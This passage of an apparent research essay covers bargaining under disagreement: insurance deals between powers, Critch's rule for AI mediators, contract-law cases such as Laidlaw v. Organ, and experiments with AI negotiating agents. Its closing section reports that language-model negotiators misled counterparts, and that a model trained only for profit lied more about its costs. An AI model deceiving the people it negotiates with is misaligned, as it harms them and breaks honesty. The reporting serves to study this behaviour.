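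Each power's utility is the logarithm to base 10 of what it gets, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The contest has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Sharing equally would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Both would prefer any division that gives each side at least 1% of the total to the contest.

If one power's chance of winning is p, it needs at least 10⁴ᵖ units to give up the contest, and the other needs 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both receive these amounts.

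| Stronger power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 |

Some deal is acceptable to both sides as long as neither is certain to win. But an even split is acceptable to both only if each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

Forethought also argues that both sides should want to sign early even when the odds are uneven. People who update correctly can't expect their probability to move in a particular direction, or they would have moved it already. Suppose one power has an 80% chance now, and next year's news is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 70%. The surplus is 8,409 today and will be 9,353 or 6,016 next year, an average of 7,685. Because the curve relating the surplus to this probability bends downwards, the possible fall in the surplus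 is always larger than the equally likely rise.

The fall of 724 overstates what the two powers lose by waiting a year, though. They can still divide the full 10,000 units next year, and much of the change comes from the stronger side's improved bargaining position. If they wait and then share the surplus equally, the stronger power gets either 5,308 or 6,989 units, which it values the same as a certain 6,091. The weaker gets either 4,692 or 3,011, which it values the same as a certain 3,759. The two certain amounts add up to 9,850, so the delay loses them about 150 units. Both would do better by signing now for, say, 6,150 and 3,850. The greater danger in waiting is that one side may become certain of winning before they sign.

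None of the deals in the essay depends on disagreement about the odds. The two powers agree that each has a 50% chance, so they are buying insurance from each other. Disagreement would make their deal harder. If each power were 95% sure of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. Like the two gentlemen before their duel, they would fight because both were overconfident. More accurate beliefs would then make the deal possible, so it could be well worth taking the time to find out the real odds.

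Forethought also considers deals between individuals. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if total resources are large and 10 if they are small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about the average amount she gets, while Bob's utility is logarithmic. If Bob pays Annie 30 when resources are large and she pays him 8 when they are small, her average rises from 55 to 66. The guaranteed amount Bob would accept instead of his gamble rises from about 31.6 to 35.5.

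Other deals concern moral questions. Ava and Ben both give a 10% chance to a moral theory under which resources can do a hundred times as much good. Ava cares how much good resources do, and Ben doesn't. Each has 50 units whether or not the theory is true. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if it is true, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. Ben's expected amount rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040. By Duffie's algebra, someone who cared equally about both cases but gave the theory a 92% chance would make the same trades as Ava.

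### Regret, enforcement and ways out

The main objection Forethought considers is that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. They may misunderstand what future resources could do for them, or act on moral views they later reject. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

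Enforcement is also a problem, because a power that can take everything by breaking its promise has little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, or hand enforcement to AI systems that would act even against the country that built them. Forethought is unsure whether this would work but is more hopeful than not. Individuals could use ordinary contracts, but common law courts generally don't enforce promises of income from contracts that don't yet exist.

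Forethought proposes several safeguards:

- People could have to show that they understand a deal before they may enter it.
- A cap of perhaps 10% could limit how much of their future resources anyone can stake.
- An agreement could cover a fixed period, after which the parties renegotiate. This has a cost of its own, because a side that has pulled ahead by then will demand better terms.
- An impartial body could void a deal if a party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI model decide this.

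A voiding rule needs careful wording. Suppose the two powers agree on an even split when each has a 50% chance, and a year later one of them has a 95% chance. That power would now want at least 6,310 units but has promised to accept 5,000. If it could void the treaty because its beliefs had become more accurate, the treaty would fail just when the weaker side needed it, so signing it would have protected neither power. The stronger power would have a much better case for voiding the treaty if its own files had already shown a 95% chance on the day of signing and its negotiators had misread them.

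Forethought acknowledges that an adjudicator would have trouble telling a mistake at the time of signing from mere regret. Knowing the type of deal makes this somewhat easier. Ann and Bob's bet on the coin can't be good for both of them under any belief they later come to share, so later beliefs can show that it was a mistake. The two powers' treaty was good for both at the odds they shared. If those odds were well founded, no later change in them can show that the insurance was a mistake.

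## Whether an AI negotiator should favour the better-informed party, 2020 to 2026

An adjudicator who can void a contract reviews it after the parties have signed. An AI system could also take part in the negotiation, representing one party or mediating between them.

A representative works for one party, as a lawyer or an estate agent does. If it knows more than the other side, it will normally use that knowledge for its client, within any legal duty of disclosure. A mediator has no client to favour. Suppose it is helping Alice and Bob choose a policy for the robot that divides the cake, and has good evidence that Alice is right about the colour. It can write the bet they both want into the policy, which will usually give Alice the whole cake, or it can look for terms that don't depend on Bob's mistake. A joint agent that keeps acting for both parties after they sign faces the same choice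 with every decision.

### More agreements, but worse ones

In his 2020 interview with Filan, Critch defended the bet as a way to get people to sign. A party that expects more from the deal, by its own current beliefs, is less likely to fall back on its best alternative to the deal.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy a separate robot instead, worth between 15 and 30 to each of them, with every value equally likely. The mediator can make one proposal. If it proposes an even split, worth 20 to each, each has a one-third chance of accepting, so both accept 11% of the time. If it proposes the bet, from which each expects 27, each has an 80% chance of accepting, so both accept 64% of the time.

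But under any shared belief, the bet gives the two parties a total of 30, and their BATNAs are worth at least 30 together, so their combined result would have been at least as good if they had walked away from every one of those agreements. The even split produces fewer agreements, but each is good for both parties whatever the colour of the cake. In this example, the only agreements betting adds are ones that look good to parties whose beliefs contradict each other.

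Critch would reply that failed negotiations also hurt outsiders. He worries about countries fighting over AI technology as they might over oil, and about companies wasting effort in disputes over technical standards. If a breakdown would harm outsiders more than the bet harms Alice and Bob, there is a good case for the bet. Harm to the parties themselves adds to that case only if they underestimate it, because their BATNAs already account for the harm they correctly foresee.

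### Paying people to find things out

Lawyers have another reason for letting the better-informed party profit. Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, asked whether someone who knows that the other party is mistaken has a duty to say so. According to *Mistake in Contract*, his answer depends on how that person found out. People who deliberately search for information should be able to profit from it, since otherwise they would have little reason to search. The law doesn't need to protect information that people find by chance.

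The U.S. Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) shows how much better information can be worth to one party. On the evening of 18 February 1815, Hector Organ was negotiating in New Orleans to buy 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco from Francis Girault, of the firm Peter Laidlaw & Co. That night, three men brought news from the British fleet that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. One of the men had a brother with a one-third share in the profits of the purchase, and the brother told Organ the next morning. Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise, before Girault had heard. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and the seller's lawyer later argued that Organ had stayed silent. They closed the sale at $7,544.69. The news raised the tobacco's value by 30% to 50%, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800.

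The sellers took the tobacco back and Organ sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a buyer doesn't have to reveal outside news that affects the price when both sides have equal access to the sources of such news, but that neither side may say anything that tends to mislead the other. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had said anything of that kind.

The case is weak support for rewarding knowledge. Organ heard the news through a business associate, apparently without searching for it, and a handbill made it public at 8 o'clock the same morning. His head start did little more than move a few thousand dollars from one merchant to another. Knowing the colour of Alice and Bob's cake early is similar, because it doesn't make the cake any bigger. A test drill on the plot of land is different, because the result could stop someone from digging an empty mine.

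The dispute is much older than the tobacco case. Cicero describes a merchant who brings corn to Rhodes during a famine and knows that many more ships are close behind. The Stoic Diogenes thought the merchant could keep quiet and sell at the current price, while his pupil Antipater thought he had to tell the buyers. Cicero agreed with Antipater. The French jurist Pothier, whom the lawyer for the tobacco sellers cited, held that a fair sale requires equality, which is lost when one party knows more about the goods than the other. But he accepted that courts seldom enforce this standard, because commerce would suffer if people could easily undo their contracts. He also found Cicero's view hard to defend when the hidden fact concerns the market rather than the goods. These are rules for people who bargain for themselves, and Pothier's equality seems a more natural standard for a mediator.

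A mediator can also pay for knowledge without giving anyone more priority weight. The field in the earlier example yields 100 without a weather forecast and 150 with one. If the forecast costs Bob 30 and he and Alice have equal weights, he gets 75 and keeps 45 after paying. He would have had 50 without the forecast, so he doesn't buy it. With a weight of 60%, he gets 90 and keeps 60, and Alice also gets 60. But the mediator could achieve the same result by refunding Bob's 30 from the harvest and splitting the remaining 120 equally.

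The refund pays for one forecast, whereas a higher weight affects all of the robot's later decisions. A mediator that gives refunds needs to check what the forecast cost and whether it was any good. Critch's rule avoids those checks, but it also rewards predictions that are useful to no one.

### What the less informed party can lose

Critch himself doesn't recommend the rule. When asked how it could do harm, he imagined somebody simply running the formula. Everyone would be excited to sign because the deal would look excellent according to their own beliefs, but those whose beliefs were wrong would later suffer badly.

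Critch used the interview itself as a small-scale example. Suppose he knows little about the company that makes the recording software and assumes it takes reasonable care of people's data. Filan knows that it doesn't and that Critch is unaware of this. Critch agrees to the interview because of his false belief. He later learns that someone has downloaded the recording and recovered his neighbour's conversations from faint background sound, so the agreement has left him worse off.

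The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have nothing left to learn from each other, but in this example Critch would have changed his mind if Filan had spoken up. The example is therefore a strong argument against using the rule before the parties have shared what they know, but a weaker one against using it when they still disagree afterwards. The neighbour never agreed to anything, and neither party's beliefs can justify harming him.

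Critch also fears that the losses will compound. Within a single machine, a party with poor beliefs loses weight with each bet, but an early win doesn't improve the winner's later predictions, because both parties' beliefs are fixed when they sign. Over a series of deals, the winner can use money and influence to get data and skilled forecasters, which help to win the next deal. Critch's example is a world in which the 1% of people who can afford to make the best predictions about where resources will go end up controlling most of those resources.

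Critch suggests that informed trade might one day be a right, as education is now. He admits that this would create much more work in the economy, because somebody would have to produce information for people whenever they entered a trade. Filan objects that some knowledge is hard to convey. Critch might know from a lifetime of conversations how he would come across on a podcast, but couldn't easily put all of that into words for his host.

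Filan also pointed out that people with different beliefs already trade on the stock market, which seems stable and works reasonably well. Critch, who once worked in finance, wouldn't abolish the market, but he cited the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that many people object to it. Filan answered that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can still buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Critch replied that nobody becomes a billionaire by buying index funds.

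An index fund lets people own shares without betting against better-informed traders. Critch's rule lets Bob do something similar by signing with Alice's probabilities instead of his own. His probability for each observation then matches hers, so their weights never change. But to protect himself this way, Bob has to suspect that Alice knows more than he does and find out what she really believes. People who are confidently wrong are most at risk, and they see no reason to adopt anyone else's probabilities.

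### Five rules for a mediator

The table applies five possible rules to the cake. Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and without a deal they get the even split. Alice's belief, 90% for red, is the more accurate one. The fifth rule appears twice because its result depends on how high the floor is.

| Rule | What the robot does | Each expects when signing | Bob's average, if red is 90% likely |
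|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the bets | whole cake to whoever was right about the colour | 27 | 3 |
| Share information, then bargain | half each, once Bob accepts Alice's evidence | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weights and one pooled belief | half each | 20 | 20 |
| Refuse terms that fail at every shared belief | half each | 20 | 20 |
| No weight may fall below 20% | whole cake to whoever was right about the colour | 27 | 3 |
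| No weight may fall below 40% | half each | 20 | 20 |

#### Settle the bets

This rule makes the deal as attractive as possible by the parties' current beliefs, so they should be more likely to sign than under any other rule. It is unfair to whoever turns out to be wrong. It also gives Alice and Bob a reason to misreport their beliefs, since each can gain by claiming to be less sure of the colour than they are.

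#### Share information first

Critch would like institutions that govern powerful AI systems to share what they know, so that none starts out better informed than the others. He notes that a designer should usually leave people's preferences alone, but that people can improve one another's beliefs by exchanging information.

Sharing information has drawbacks. *Taking Information Seriously*, an article on contract law, points out that disclosure can distract people from other, more important information, so a mediator that gives Bob a thousand pages about cakes may leave him no better informed. Sharing can also make insurance impossible, as it would if two neighbours learned which of their plots had ore before they signed a pact to share it. A mediator should therefore settle agreements to share risks before it announces who has been lucky. Finally, Alice loses 7 if Bob learns the truth about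 the cake, so she has a reason to withhold her evidence.

Parties sometimes reveal evidence they would rather hide. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, models a plaintiff and a defendant who disagree about who would win at trial and can buy an AI system's prediction of the verdict. In the simplest version, the prediction is always right, the buyer can prove what the prediction was, and each side knows whether the other has bought it.

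For example, suppose the plaintiff is suing for $100,000, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $2,000 and the defendant $30,000. The plaintiff thinks there is a 70% chance of winning and so won't settle for less than $68,000. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 20% and won't pay more than $50,000. They go to trial, which costs them $32,000 together whoever wins. Their current beliefs prevent a settlement, but if they agreed on the plaintiff's chance of winning, whatever the figure, some settlement would be better for both than a trial.

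A prediction removes the obstacle. If it shows that the plaintiff will lose, the plaintiff drops the case. If it shows that the plaintiff will win, the two sides settle for $114,000, halfway between the $98,000 the plaintiff would keep after a trial and the $130,000 the trial would cost the defendant. Based on their own beliefs, the defendant would pay up to $27,200 for the prediction and the plaintiff up to $11,800, so a seller who charges $20,000 will sell it only to the defendant.

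The defendant will show the plaintiff a favourable prediction and hide an unfavourable one. But the plaintiff knows the defendant has bought a prediction, and can infer from the defendant's silence that it was unfavourable. Either way, both sides learn the verdict and nobody pays for a trial. Gans finds that parties who agree on the odds from the start don't buy the prediction, because they can settle at once and save the fee.

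This result is encouraging for mediators because it shows that better information can produce agreements as well as prevent them, but it depends on assumptions that often fail. For example, if Critch didn't know that Filan had looked into the recording software, he could infer nothing from Filan's silence about it. A less reliable prediction would also leave the two sides less sure of each other's beliefs, which Gans says would complicate the analysis. Gans doesn't examine whether the litigants might buy the prediction together, which is roughly what a mediator could arrange.

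#### Use fixed weights and one pooled belief

Under this rule, the mediator combines the parties' probabilities into one set and maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. No party loses influence over the joint agent's aims by forecasting poorly. But a party that is sure it is right may refuse to sign, as Dai's two AIs refused to merge in the alien safe example.

Parties also have a reason to exaggerate their beliefs, even when they want the same thing. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the largest harvest, and their robot plants rice if the average of their reported chances of a wet season is at least 50%, and wheat otherwise. Alice believes 60% and Bob 30%, which average 45%, so the robot will plant wheat. Alice thinks this is a mistake and reports 80%, which raises the average to 55%. Bob can bring it down to 40% by reporting zero, and the robot then acts on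 two exaggerated reports.

A mediator could discourage this by paying each party according to its logarithmic score. A party then expects to earn the most by reporting its beliefs honestly, as long as the payment matters more to it than its influence on the crop. But payments that depend on accuracy are a kind of bet, and the worse forecaster will lose money on average. That party's loss is limited, though, and it keeps its influence over what the robot does.

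#### Refuse terms that fail at every shared belief

A mediator can apply this rule, the second condition of the no-betting test, without deciding who is right about the cake. The rule would still allow insurance and deals that create value despite a disagreement. It only partly protects the less informed party. For example, it allows the sale of the plot at a price of 44 to a neighbour with a special use for it, although the seller loses if the neighbour's estimate of the ore is more accurate.

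Under the rule, the parties gain nothing by misreporting their probabilities, because the mediator doesn't need them. But the rule gives them a reason to misreport their utilities, which the mediator does need. Duffie's algebra shows that Ann can get her oil bet approved by claiming that she needs money more when oil is expensive.

A negotiator that refuses to build bets into a deal may lose fewer agreements than Critch's argument suggests, because the parties can often bet elsewhere. If Alice and Bob want to gamble on the colour of the cake, they can bet $10 and let the robot divide the cake evenly. Leaving the bet out makes them reject the deal only if they can't stake anything comparable outside it. Two nations that disagree about how a powerful AI system will behave may be in that position.

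#### Set a floor under each party's weight

A floor limits how much influence a party can lose, but it doesn't directly limit how badly the party can do. With a floor of 20%, the robot sees a red cake and raises Alice's weight to 80% instead of 90%. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 24 and splitting it evenly is worth 20, so Bob still gets nothing. He is sure to get half only if the floor is above one third. A 20% floor matters much more over a long series of observations, such as the 500 coin flips.

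Confident parties may reject a minimum weight, and it also weakens the incentive to report carefully. While a party's weight is at the minimum, a wild prediction can't lower it further.

Several of these rules work well together. A mediator could have the parties share checkable evidence, refuse terms that still fail under every belief the parties could share, and keep their remaining disagreements from changing each party's weight. Some agreements that the parties would have signed under the first rule would then go unsigned, but in the cake example the pair would have done better without those agreements.

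### Experiments with AI bargainers

The experiments so far examine agents that each bargain for themselves or for one client, and none tests which standard of belief is right. To test that, researchers would have to give people different beliefs about some fact and have mediators handle the disagreement in different ways. The existing experiments are still useful, because a mediator has to know how far it can trust what bargaining agents report and whether people notice when they are losing.

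*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a trading game. The 216 people, recruited online, played 144 games in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. The value of every other colour was drawn separately for each player, from between 10 cents and $1, and only that player knew it. Players took turns proposing trades, nine in each game, and earned any increase in the total value of their chips.

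The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of a single kind of artificial agent, either GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agents estimated how likely the other players were to hold each set of values. Whenever a player accepted or refused a trade, these agents ruled out the values that didn't fit that choice.

In the version with three colours, the people captured 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o captured 62%. The Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80% across all versions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but bargained differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five for one. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

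The results suggest that a good model of what other people want helps a lot in bargaining. But the players were uncertain about one another's tastes and didn't disagree about any outside fact. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and machines in the same group, so the experiment doesn't show how a generous language model would fare against a demanding opponent. Both language models date from May 2024, and more recent ones may bargain very differently.

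*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, May 2026) tested what happens when one side knows more than the other. Two copies of the same model, a buyer and a seller, haggled by text over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each had a reservation price, the worst price at which it should still trade. In the four conditions, both sides, only the seller, only the buyer or neither knew the other's reservation price. Five models each went through 320 trials, 80 per condition, and nearly always reached a deal.

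With all five models, the side with less information got most of the gain, although theory predicts the opposite. The buyer got between 58% and 70% of the gain when only the seller knew both prices, and the seller got between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. The uninformed side started with a demanding offer, and the informed side moved towards it.

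The informed agents were losing even though they weren't candid. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also judged the transcripts, scoring the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When one side knew more, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One seller misstated its own costs twice in a single negotiation.

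The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain when it was the better-informed side. Training it as a seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Honesty scores fell by about 0.35 for the trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for the trained sellers. One version of the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money by trading. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 percentage points where one side knew more.

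The model lied even though its training rewarded only profit. A mediator that relies on the parties' agents to report their beliefs and BATNAs should therefore expect false reports, particularly from agents trained to win. The evidence is limited to one trained model, ten kinds of cheap goods, and lies about reservation prices. Agents might be more or less honest about their forecasts, which a mediator can at least compare with what later happens.

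Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a field test of agents with unequal ability. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. The company's Claude model first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then negotiated on the office messaging system without human help. In the run whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

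The company also ran the market three more times without exchanging anything. In two of the four runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. In these mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku (p = 0.001). Across all four runs, as a seller, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item (p = 0.030), and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015). These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One person's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

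The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly seemed to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and there were too few of them to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. The prices show a disadvantage that the fairness ratings don't reflect, so a mediator that waits for the weaker side to complain may never learn of it.
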